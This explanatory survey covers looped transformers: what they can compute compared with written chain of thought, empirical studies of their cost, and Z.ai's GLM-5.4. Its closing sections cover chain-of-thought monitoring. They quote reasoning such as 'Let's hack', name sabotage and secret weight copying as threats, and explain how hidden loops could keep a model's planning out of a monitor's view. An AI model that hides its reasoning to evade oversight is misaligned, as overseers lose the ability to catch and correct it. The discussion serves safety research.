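The proof relies on the fact that two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. The model combines the shuffles in pairs in the first loop, then combines the results in pairs in each later loop, so after ten loops a single position holds the combined effect of 1,024 shuffles. Applying them one at a time from left to right would take 1,024 steps. The same method works for any machine with a fixed number of states, because each symbol maps each state to a next state, and these mappings can be combined in the same way. The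 permutation task that Christiano and colleagues used has the same shortcut, but here it is applied to a list of different permutations.

The construction has an 8-layer block and nine layers after it, so 1,024 symbols take 89 layers in sequence. A model without shared weights needs only 45. The looped block uses the same weights in every loop, so it must compute which positions still take part in the current one, while an unshared layer can have those positions built into its weights.

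The unshared version needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n symbols, so a fixed stack of 60 layers can handle 8,192 symbols, and each further doubling requires four more layers. For this kind of problem, a little extra depth allows for much longer text, and a modest number of loops would be enough.

The second problem is connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of points and links. Chains of inference often have this form, with facts as links. Here the looped block has only two layers, with 17 layers before it and one after. The first loop finds every pair of points joined by a path of at most two links. Each later loop doubles that limit, to four links, then eight, by checking for every pair whether some midpoint is within reach of both. A network of 128 points needs seven loops, or 32 layers in all.

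The construction needs few loops only because it checks all midpoints at once, which takes very many positions. It gives every combination of start, midpoint and end its own padding token, a blank like the pause tokens described earlier. For 128 points, that makes about 2.1 million padding tokens, on top of 16,384 tokens that describe the network.

However, width doesn't replace depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its vectors or its padding grow polynomially with the length of the text.

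### Padding and more loops

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in TC0. They also proved that adding about log n loops to these padded transformers extends this to exactly TC1, about (log n)² loops to exactly TC2, and so on for higher powers. Together, these classes make up NC. Formula evaluation is in NC1, which lies inside TC1, so about log n loops are enough for it.

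One direction of the proof is short. Each loop is a constant-depth circuit, so log n loops form a circuit of depth proportional to log n, and the model can compute only what circuits of that depth can.

The proof of the other direction has three parts. First, a padding token for each choice of k positions in the text lets a fixed stack evaluate any logical statement about k positions, including statements of the form "for most pairs of positions". A logic with such statements is known to express everything in TC0. Second, the model can therefore translate one problem into another, and adding the loops for connectivity allows a stronger kind of translation. Third, every problem in TC1 translates into the single problem of computing the output of a circuit of that depth from its description. A looped transformer can therefore solve any problem in TC1 by first translating it into this one, then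 looping to resolve the circuit's gates level by level.

These proofs use an idealised transformer, in which each attention head attends only to the positions with the highest score and splits its weight equally among them. Real attention can approximate this on short texts but not on long ones. This seems to matter less since *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that the complexity classes hardly change with the type of attention or the width of the model, as long as each position has enough memory to store its own place in the text. The number format matters more. With a fixed number of bits per number, the padded model drops from TC0 to AC0, the corresponding class without majority gates, so it can no longer count over long texts. Looping raises the class of both versions in the same way.

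### Loops against written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's results suggest that log n written steps do less than log n loops, even though each step also runs the whole stack again. They report that transformers with about log n steps of chain of thought remain in TC0, as do transformers with none.

This is because each token carries little information. If each step writes one of two tokens, a chain of ten steps can take only 1,024 forms. A circuit can examine all 1,024 at once, checking every step in parallel to find the chain the model would have written, and read the answer from that chain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible chains is enormous for a real text, but it still grows as a polynomial in n, which is all the proof requires. A loop passes on the full vectors at every position, which have far too many possible values for a circuit to try them all.

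In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) extended the comparison to computations in general. They describe a computation as a graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation uses the result of another. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest path. They proved that a chain of thought can carry out the computation by writing down one node after another, in a number of steps proportional to the size. They also proved that a looped transformer can do it in a number of loops proportional to the depth. For the balanced formula, the number of steps therefore scales with its 1,023 operations, and the number of loops with its ten levels.

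Xu and Sato's theorem for loops has conditions that the one for written steps doesn't need. A chain of thought can store each result in the new position it gains with every token, but a looped model has only the positions it started with. They therefore assume that the memory needed for the results it must hold at any one time grows at most in proportion to the input size. The formula meets this condition because it never requires holding more than 512 results at once, but a search that keeps many candidate answers open might not.

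*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) drops that condition by letting the vectors get longer as the problem grows. Looped transformers can then solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ when the number of loops grows in proportion to (log n)ᵏ. With the same number of written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, because a constant-depth circuit can simulate any log n consecutive steps. Loops can therefore solve more problems for every k, if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ really differ. Continuous thoughts in the style of Coconut do as well as loops in this analysis, but they depend more heavily on the growing vectors, since each thought adds only one vector to hold the results of a whole level of the circuit.

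Xu and Sato's assumption is strong because it allows a different model for each input length, with as many parameters as the computation requires. In practice, a developer has one model with vectors of fixed length. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions are closer to practice in this respect, because a single set of weights handles inputs of every length.

Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps also leaves out how much computation each requires. With a KV cache, a written step computes only the newest position, while a loop in these models recomputes all of them. The balanced formula has 2,047 symbols without its brackets, so ten loops over it process 20,470 positions. Reading the formula once and then writing 1,023 tokens processes about 3,070. If the looped block and the other model's stack of layers are equally large, the looped model does nearly seven times as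 much arithmetic, though in ten rounds. Xu and Sato defend the comparison as a measure of waiting time, arguing that a cached step leaves most of the processor idle while it fetches data from memory, whereas a loop keeps it busy. By that argument, a loop takes about as long as a written step, but this becomes less plausible as longer texts use up the processor's idle capacity.

Loops can also imitate written reasoning step by step. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for any transformer that writes m reasoning tokens, there is a looped one that reaches the same result with m loops. The looped model needs a few more layers, slightly longer vectors, a few more attention heads and m dummy tokens after the input. In each loop, it computes the next reasoning token and places that token's input vector at the next dummy position. A counter keeps the other positions from changing.

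This shows that a loop can do at least as much as a written step, if the model always writes its most probable token. But a chain of 727 tokens becomes 727 loops, each of which runs over the whole text to update a single position. Looping shortens the reasoning only when many positions can make progress in the same loop.

Another theorem by Saunshi and colleagues qualifies the claim that depth needs few parameters. A single looped layer can imitate any unshared stack of the same depth, but if the stack has R different layers, the looped layer needs R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward network about R times as wide, because it holds all the layers side by side and uses one in each loop. Looping saves parameters when the steps of a computation resemble each other, as the levels of a formula do. The steps in a question tree may have less in common if one node compares building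 costs and another judges the risk of flooding, though splitting questions and combining answers do recur.

### Where sampling helps

Written reasoning has one theoretical advantage over loops because a model normally picks its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes. Xu and Sato used this randomness to prove a result favouring written reasoning on problems that involve estimating the number of solutions, such as the number of ways to pair every worker with a suitable job. Randomised methods can estimate this number to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, with a small chance of failure. No known method without randomness can do the same.

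A model that samples its chain of thought can run any such randomised method. If some of these problems require randomness, a deterministic looped model cannot solve them, even with a polynomial number of loops.

The difference here comes from randomness, and writing out tokens is only one way to get it. The theorem compares a sampled chain of thought with deterministic loops. It doesn't cover a looped model that also samples its tokens, or one like Huginn, which starts each computation from random numbers. However, Huginn's training pushes the loops to settle on the same state from every starting point, which would tend to remove the randomness.

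### Problems that stay sequential

Some problems in P seem to have no fast parallel method. The hardest are the P-complete problems, and if any one of them were in NC, all of P would be. One P-complete problem is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which differs from evaluating a formula only in that several later gates may use the same result. The cutting method for unbalanced formulas fails on circuits because copying each shared result for every gate that uses it can make the circuit exponentially larger. A question tree whose sub-answers feed into several later questions has the same structure.

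Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning as another case. Shallow circuits probably can't find a good plan for a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes a series of actions with uncertain results. This is a fairly ordinary problem, which suggests the limit could affect more than artificial examples.

A looped model cannot solve these problems with a number of loops proportional to log n, or to any fixed power of log n, unless NC equals P. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore describe looping with padding as less powerful than chain of thought, but they are comparing few loops with many written steps. A looped model can imitate a chain of thought if it has as many loops as the chain has steps, but it then takes as many rounds as the chain.

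In the question tree with dependent sub-questions, each of the 727 calls needs the previous call's answer. The tree is therefore as deep as it is large, and the general theorems give 727 rounds for both loops and written steps. A shortcut exists if each call only passes along a small amount of state, as with the cups, but there may be none if each call has to read and weigh a page of findings from the previous one. The theory thus supports using loops for distillation most strongly when the tree is wide, but wide trees already have a short critical path.

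### From possible weights to trained ones

All of these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The proofs use weights constructed by hand.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested this for the shuffling problem. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and measured the longest sequence that each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four that the unshared construction needs. On the fitted line, 24 layers correspond to about 310 shuffles. With six layers, each doubling of the vectors' length added only about seven shuffles. Adding depth therefore helped far more than adding width, as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that transformers can learn to use depth this way, although the results come from the best of several training runs for each size. Every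 layer had its own weights, so the experiment leaves open whether a shared block would learn this as well.

More recently, Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026) did use loops, in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*. They studied models that choose among given answers in a single forward pass, and retrained one of them, the 28-layer Von, to run a block of nine middle layers up to four times. The model had to work out how two objects lie relative to each other from a chain of statements about their neighbours. Accuracy fell halfway to the level of guessing at chains of about 6.4 statements with one pass through the block, and at 9.6 with four.

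Combining neighbouring statements in pairs would work here too. If each of the three extra passes had doubled the number of statements Von could handle, it would have reached about 51. Running the extra passes on a model trained for only one pass did not produce the gain, and neither did a different rule for updating the state between passes, even after full retraining. The training problems had at most five statements, so training did little to favour the doubling method. The resulting loops were useful but fell far short of the best that the theory allows.

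## The case that a loop is worth less than a layer

The theorems show what a looped model can compute, but ordinary layers may be a better use of the same computation. Running a block a second time takes as much arithmetic as running a new block of the same size. The new block has its own weights, so an unshared model of the same depth could imitate the looped one by learning identical weights in every block. Looping saves memory and may steer training towards methods that repeat, but it doesn't reduce the computation per layer.

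How well looping does depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model loops six layers four times. At equal parameters, the baseline is six layers run once, which do a quarter of the computation. At equal depth, it is 24 separate layers, which have four times the layer weights. At equal computation, it can be any model that uses the same total computation, such as six layers run once but trained on about four times as much text. When a paper reports that a looped model matches one twice its size, "size" usually means parameter count, and the looped model may well have used more computation than the larger one.

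### Reasoning and recall

Saunshi and colleagues compared looped models with models whose layers have separate weights, at equal parameter count and at equal depth. In their addition task, a model reads up to 32 three-digit numbers and gives the sum without intermediate steps. With 32 numbers, a model with 12 separate layers got every sum right, a single layer got none, and a single layer looped 12 times got 99.6%.

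The lookup task uses a string of 256 letters drawn from an alphabet of four. The model finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this from there, up to 32 times. One layer scored 49%, the same layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%. On symbolic versions of grade-school arithmetic problems, one layer scored 24.5%. Two loops raised that to 52.3%, four to 69.9%, and eight to 73.2%, the same as eight separate layers.

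On these tasks, a loop was worth about as much as a layer. These tasks are close to ideal for looping because each repeats a small operation and requires no knowledge of the world. Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for perplexity, which measures prediction error, so lower is better.

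| | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, looped twice | 4 layers, looped six times | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8.16 | 7.90 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
| Questions answered from memory | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9 | 30.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 26.7 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Reasoning primitives | 35.7 | 51.2 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

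The reasoning primitives are small exercises such as following a chain of variable assignments (a = 1, c = a, what is c?). Looping 12 layers twice closed 37% of the gap between models with 12 and 24 separate layers on questions answered from memory, and scored higher than the 24-layer model on the primitives. In a separate series of models with different numbers of loops, accuracy grew with the logarithm of depth. For the primitives, it grew 1.19 times as fast when the depth came from loops as when it came from new layers.

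Recall is probably weak because a model stores facts in its weights, and loops add no weights. Zhu and colleagues similarly attributed Ouro's advantage to better use of knowledge, not greater capacity to store it. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) describes a design that adds storage separately, in memory banks from which the model retrieves learned knowledge. Each layer can also repeat, with a learned stopping rule modelled on PonderNet's.

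Two further results from Saunshi and colleagues complicate this division between reasoning and recall. One of their models has four separate layers at each end and four in the middle that run four times, so it stores 12 layers and runs 24. It scored 11.0% on questions answered from memory, almost the same as the 24-layer model, but only 28.3% on mathematical word problems. The loop's position seems to affect recall a good deal, even when the number of weights stays the same.

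They also trained a 24-layer unshared model with a penalty that pushed each layer's weights towards those of the layer four places further up. It had a perplexity of 7.38 and scored 36.4% on word problems, 57.2% on the primitives and 12.5% on questions from memory, higher than any of the looped models. A weaker penalty lowered the score on the primitives to 42.5%, so the effect isn't entirely consistent. Still, the benefit for reasoning seems to come from layers doing similar work, which doesn't require them to share weights. At equal depth, the main reason to loop is then to save memory.

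### Putting a number on a loop

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated the value of a loop from 116 training runs. All their main models run 20 layers. Two at each end are always separate, and the 16 layer passes in between come from 16 separate layers, eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. Models of the same width therefore cost almost the same to run per token. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted one formula to all the runs:

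error = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_loop)^−α + B × D^−β.

The error is measured on unseen text, r is the number of loops, and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, and N_loop is the number in the shared block. The remaining letters are fitted constants, of which φ measures how much an extra loop helps compared with a separate block. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, while at 0 the three extra passes would add nothing.

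The fit gave 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are then worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 separate blocks. Applied to the 20-layer models, leaving out the small matrix that feeds the input into each loop, this gives:

| Loops | Layers run | Layers stored | Equivalent separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 11.6 |
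| 8 | 20 | 6 | 9.2 |

The last column counts parameters; serial depth is 20 layers in every row. By this measure, looping helps a small model but wastes computation. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an unshared model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an unshared model with a billion. When they trained two models with about 20 times the computation of their largest earlier runs, the one with four loops still had a loss 0.061 nats higher than the other, which means its perplexity was about 6% higher.

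The exponent φ depends on the model's architecture and training. Backpropagating through only the later half of the loops lowered φ to 0.38, but prediction error still fell because the saved computation allowed training on more text. Huginn's training used the same kind of shortcut, so its loops may also be worth less than they could be. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel vectors between loops and learn how to mix them, raised φ to 0.65. Some models with two loops then matched the unshared models. But Schwethelm and colleagues did not add hyperconnections to the unshared models, which might have improved them as well.

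These results are all for predicting ordinary text. On mathematics and the reasoning primitives, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and unshared models, and they regard the relation between φ and reasoning as unresolved. Sharing weights hurt performance less on questions that test stored knowledge than on text in general. This fits poorly with the idea that looping harms recall most, but models this small may know too little for the test to be a good one.

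### When memory is fixed

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) held the number of parameters constant, as a developer would have to on a device with limited memory. They first had to keep training stable. In their analysis, the vectors grew out of control when the part of the update that carries the old state forward could enlarge it at every loop. Parcae restricts that part so that it always shrinks the old state.

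The resulting models loop the middle third of their layers eight times. With 770 million parameters, Parcae scored 25.07 on Core, a collection of language benchmarks, compared with 22.42 for an unshared model of the same size and 25.45 for one with 1.3 billion. Looping therefore closed 87.5% of the gap between the two unshared models (2.65 of 3.03 points), which the abstract loosely describes as up to 87.5% of the quality of a transformer twice the size.

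Running a third of the layers eight times and the rest once takes 3⅓ times as many layer passes as running every layer once. The larger unshared model, with 1.3 billion parameters, has only about 1.7 times as many parameters as the smaller one. So if memory were not a constraint, the larger model would need less compute than the looped one and perform slightly better.

Prairie and colleagues also compared models at equal parameters and equal training computation, which lets the unshared model train on more text.

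| Parameters | Training computation (10¹⁸ operations) | Core score, looped | Core score, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140 million | 64 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 32 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370 million | 128 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

At each model size, looping did worse than not looping at the smallest compute budget and better at the largest. A small model gains less and less from extra text, and at some point another pass over its layers helps more. In the fitted trend, the best number of loops grows as the 0.40 power of computation and the best amount of text as the 0.78 power, so ten times the computation calls for about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text.

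These results don't contradict those of Schwethelm and colleagues, because only Schwethelm's unshared models could have more weights than the looped ones. Both studies used small models, and Parcae leaves open whether its trends continue at larger scales.

Some results do favour loops. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, cite a study in which looped models outperformed non-looped ones with the same parameter count, computation per token and KV cache size. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The looped models had narrower vectors and more experts. Extra experts add weights with little extra computation, so they can recover some of the storage that looping gives up.

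### Repeating the layers of a finished model

The easiest way to add a loop is to rerun some of a trained model's layers without further training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that this usually makes the model worse. The later layers were trained on vectors that had passed through the repeated layers once, and a second pass shifts those vectors further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that repetition pushes the vectors outside their normal range.

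Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by taking smaller steps. If g is the block and the software runs it K times, each pass moves the state only part of the way to the block's output:

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/K) × xₖ + (1/K) × g(xₖ).

Suppose each full pass through the block adds 6 to some number in the vector. Plain repetition with two passes adds 12. With K = 2, each pass adds 3, so the total change is 6, which is what the later layers were trained to receive. If the block computes a different update from the halfway state, the second pass can correct the first.

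In Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers, looping the middle four layers twice raised the average score over 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Looping the middle six lowered it by 0.82 points, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7, to about half the original score. The largest highlighted gain was 2.64 points, for a related four-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Mixture-of-experts models needed a different order, with each layer repeating before the next one ran. Otherwise the router sent tokens to different experts on each pass, and the resulting noise could outweigh the refinement from looping.

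These gains provide little evidence that finished models have spare depth. The smaller steps approximate the same end state that a single pass does, perhaps more accurately. The method isn't designed to carry a computation further, which a distilled question tree would need.

Training the model with the loop might change this. Sukthanker and Cameron gave each looped model a twin, trained on the same data for the same number of steps without the loop. They then required the looped model to beat both its twin and the best unlooped use of the same computation. The loops added 25% to 29% to the cost of each token. These are the mean scores on two sets of mathematics problems after a short fine-tune:

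| Model | Twin without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained from looping, partly because it finished answers that would otherwise have run past the token limit. Forcing the unlooped model to stop reasoning and answer shortly before the limit raised its score to about 54%, a larger gain than looping gave. When both models followed this rule and used equal computation, the looped model still scored higher, at 57.3% compared with 54.8%.

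The larger models' high scores in the table suggest that the problems were too easy. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore added harder benchmarks, on which the unlooped 9B model beat the 4B model by 6 to 13 points. Looping the 4B model changed its score on them by less than a point. But the looped models were post-trained on at most half a billion tokens, compared with about 50 billion in the conversions by McLeish and colleagues. The result is therefore good evidence against adding loops with brief post-training to models of this size, but weaker evidence against loops that are trained for longer.

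Berghaus and colleagues got a better result for looping with models that choose among given answers. A version of Von with separate layers for each pass had nearly twice the parameters but only came close to the looped version. Training the single-pass model for longer did not close the gap either. On spatial problems with more statements than any in training, a looped model with 400 million parameters got 87.0% right, while a single-pass model of the same family with a billion parameters got 80.2%. The smaller model ran 55 layers and the larger one 28, but by a rough count the smaller one used about four fifths as much computation. In these problems the text supplies all the facts and the model must chain them together, much like the tasks on which Saunshi and colleagues found loops and layers about equal.

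### GLM-5.4

The Chinese company Z.ai launched a looped flagship model, GLM-5.4, in November 2026. According to iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a Russian news report, it has 750 billion parameters and runs 28 layers of the earlier GLM-5 twice. Z.ai claims that it is comparable in ability to models with two to three trillion parameters. When the report appeared on 23 November, Z.ai had not published full benchmark tables or independent results.

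Z.ai also conceded that looped models trained from scratch had done worse than ordinary transformers given the same amount of computation. It therefore started from the trained GLM-5 and adapted it to the second pass. In what the company calls a controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, this approach noticeably improved performance and increased total training computation by about 10%. Z.ai saw the largest gains in mathematics, scientific reasoning and tasks with long texts.

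DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari* adds that, according to Z.ai, conversion also beats training a looped model from scratch with the same computation. Because both models in that comparison are looped, it doesn't establish that a converted model beats an unshared model of equal depth, which would have 28 more distinct layers.

Three changes make the second pass workable. A gate sets how much the pass may change each token's vector. The second pass also reuses most of the keys and values from the first, computing new ones only for a window of nearby tokens. GLM-5.4 uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of earlier tokens, and the second pass reuses the first pass's selection. Z.ai says this controls the additional memory and serving costs for texts of up to a million tokens.

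Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 wrote 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on several of Z.ai's benchmarks, with part of the computation moving from the written chain of thought into the loops. The saving probably doesn't offset the extra computation from looping. Running 28 layers of a 60-layer stack twice would add 47% to the layer passes per token, so an answer with 10% to 14% fewer tokens would still take 26% to 32% more passes than it would without looping. Z.ai also acknowledges that the model sometimes reasons for too long, going back over a problem and correcting its own conclusions.

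The loop alone can hardly account for GLM-5.4 being compared with models of two to three trillion parameters. Even if all 750 billion of its parameters ran twice, and a repeated layer were worth as much as a new one, it would be equivalent to an unshared model with 1.5 trillion. With the exponent of 0.46 that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, the equivalent would be about one trillion. That exponent comes from much smaller models trained from scratch, so it may not apply to a converted one. GLM-5.4's additional training could also help explain the comparison, and the larger models may have been inefficient for their size.

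Z.ai plans to release the weights after further safety work. Outside researchers could then measure the model's speed and accuracy, but to isolate the loop's contribution they would also need an otherwise identical model that had the same additional training without the loop. The company is studying a version that uses more loops on harder problems, and says its next model will have more parameters and greater computational depth.

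## The case that hidden depth gives up what decomposition was for

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.4's loops replaced part of its written reasoning. This is a small benefit to users who only want answers, but it leaves slightly less to read for anyone who wants to check how the model reaches them. More loops could make that loss large.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought gives developers an unusual chance to watch a model plan. An automated monitor can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that people or software can block the action. Their argument depends on ordinary transformers needing to write out long serial reasoning as tokens, and loops let a model do more of that reasoning without writing it out.

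### Why long reasoning has to appear in writing

Results move only up the layers within a forward pass, so an ordinary transformer needs its chain of thought as working memory for any sequence of steps longer than its stack of layers. This follows from the architecture, so it holds however developers train the model.

The argument also requires that people can understand those tokens. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues rely on pretraining here, because a model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words in their usual sense when it reasons. Reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency, because it usually rewards the final answer regardless of how the reasoning reads. But the chain of thought is also more revealing when training doesn't penalise what the model writes there,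 since the model may then include things it has learned to keep out of its answers. Researchers have found phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in chains of thought.

Monitoring protects against serious harm only if causing that harm takes a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for acts such as sabotaging a project or secretly copying the model's weights to another computer, which require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave open whether it holds for the most serious harms in general. As people trust models with more high-stakes work, some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning.

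If all of this holds, a model can't work out a long, dangerous plan without writing some of it where a monitor can read it. The written part could still look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the hidden vectors, so Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring only as one safety measure among several.

A looped model can return results to earlier layers without writing tokens. Korbak and colleagues cite Huginn and Coconut as designs that might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. Such a model may still write out its reasoning, as ordinary models often do on problems they could solve without doing so. But this would only be a tendency, which training can remove. For example, a penalty on long chains of thought would encourage the model not to write out any step it can do in its loops.

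The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until other methods of understanding models provide similar insight. It allows that other considerations may override this preference.

### What remains of the question tree

Question trees rely on readable text even more than a chain of thought does. The tree with five levels and three sub-questions at each node has 363 sub-answers, and a person can inspect each one. A copy of the model that combines three sub-answers receives only their text, whereas later tokens in a chain of thought can also attend to the hidden vectors of earlier ones through the KV cache. Some of the reasoning in a chain of thought can therefore pass between tokens without being written out, as long as it moves to a higher layer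 each time.

Distillation discards all of this even without loops. But an ordinary distilled model has only 60 layers, so when a question needs more sequential steps than those layers can perform, the model must write some of them down or risk a wrong answer. This gives a developer who wants correct answers a reason to let it write. Looping the whole stack eleven times would remove that reason for the tree with independent sub-questions, because the model could complete the tree's 660-layer critical path before writing the first word of the answer.

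The developer could still run the full tree on a sample of questions and compare its answers with the model's. Agreement would be good evidence that the model answers those questions correctly, but it wouldn't show how the model reached its answers. That matters if the model might behave differently on other questions.

### Counting the hidden steps

The strength of this argument depends on how much reasoning a model can do between two readable points, which opaque serial depth measures. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the production of an entire answer as one circuit. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, the circuit contains 1,000 copies of the network, and each token feeds into the copies after it. They then mark the nodes that people can read, which for an ordinary transformer are the tokens.

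Each gate in the circuit either applies a function to one number or combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. Summing n numbers therefore adds log₂ n, rounded up, to the depth.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an algorithm that gives an upper limit on that circuit's depth. The algorithm works backwards from each readable node through the operations that produced it, stopping when it reaches another readable node. It adds up the depths of these operations, taking the longest branch wherever several meet. They take the largest total as the network's depth.

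The paper illustrates serial depth with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two rounds, and sets negative results to zero, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. If people could read the values coming out of the second hidden layer, the longest unreadable stretch would be the first 6 steps.

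Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, and again with software that applies the same algorithm to a model's code. These are the values at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
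| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The software takes a few seconds, while a person can need several hours, but its results are about 28% higher than a person's because it misses ways to merge operations. The largest Gemma model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth.

The software also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower in general. But the model they tested has only 28 layers, and if depth is proportional to the number of layers, the difference in layers accounts for about two thirds of the gap.

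### How depth grows in different designs

The differences between architectures are much larger than those between ordinary models. Let L be the number of layers, d the length of the vectors, S the number of tokens in the text and c the number of continuous thoughts. Leaving out constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find these growth rates:

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows with |
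|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log S + log d) |
| Recurrent network that passes a state from token to token | (L + S) × log d |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | c × L × (log S + log d) |
| Model with a lasting memory of hidden vectors | No limit in terms of L, S and d |

Doubling the length of a long text barely changes the depth of an ordinary transformer but nearly doubles that of the recurrent network, because each token can add a serial step to the computation of the hidden state. Some recurrent designs avoid this. Redwood Research notes that a Mamba model's state can be computed for all tokens in parallel with only a little extra depth, so Mamba counts as moderately deeper than a transformer even when the software updates the state one token at a time.

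The first row of the table applies to a looped transformer if L counts every pass through a layer. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that such a model, unlike a classic recurrent network, doesn't build up a hidden state without limit over a whole answer. Its hidden depth therefore depends on the number of loops per token, although sharing a KV cache between loops may complicate this.

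### A fixed rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which nodes people can read, and suggest two ways to judge. The user can test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a node's contents. The user can also ask what training rewarded at that node, since training to imitate human writing gives good reason to expect readable text.

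Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the second approach into a rule. A node counts as readable if pretraining first taught the model to produce something there that people understand, such as text, code or images. Its output may contain only tokens whose meaning comes from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a known purpose. Developers must not have retrained the model to use the tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden vectors. They also must not have backpropagated through the tokens, because that could shape the tokens to suit the next layer regardless of what they mean to a reader.

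The vectors carried from one loop to the next fail this rule because they are not tokens and because training adjusts them through backpropagation to be useful to the next loop. Continuous thoughts fail for the same reasons. An ordinary chain of thought passes, even if reinforcement learning has made it hard to follow. Ignoring readability lets a company calculate the depth from the design and the training plan before training starts, but it also means the measure won't detect a chain of thought that gradually becomes unreadable. Sheffield and colleagues recommend checking monitorability separately.

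Redwood Research's circuits also use more powerful gates than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. One gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights and add the results. Two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, which saves a round in many sums. With these savings, Redwood Research gets a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found by hand. Depths are therefore comparable only when calculated by the same method.

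### What loops add to a 60-layer model

In Redwood Research's formula, L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17), most of the depth comes from the long sums in each layer. Three run over the d numbers in a vector. A fourth runs over the feed-forward network's inner vector, which is usually four times as long, so the sum takes log₂ d + 2 rounds. Another combines information from the S tokens of the text. Comparing two tokens within an attention head takes 7 more rounds if the head uses vectors of 128 numbers. The remaining operations take about 8 steps. Adding these 8 steps and the 7 rounds to the 2 extra rounds for the inner vector gives the formula's 17. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

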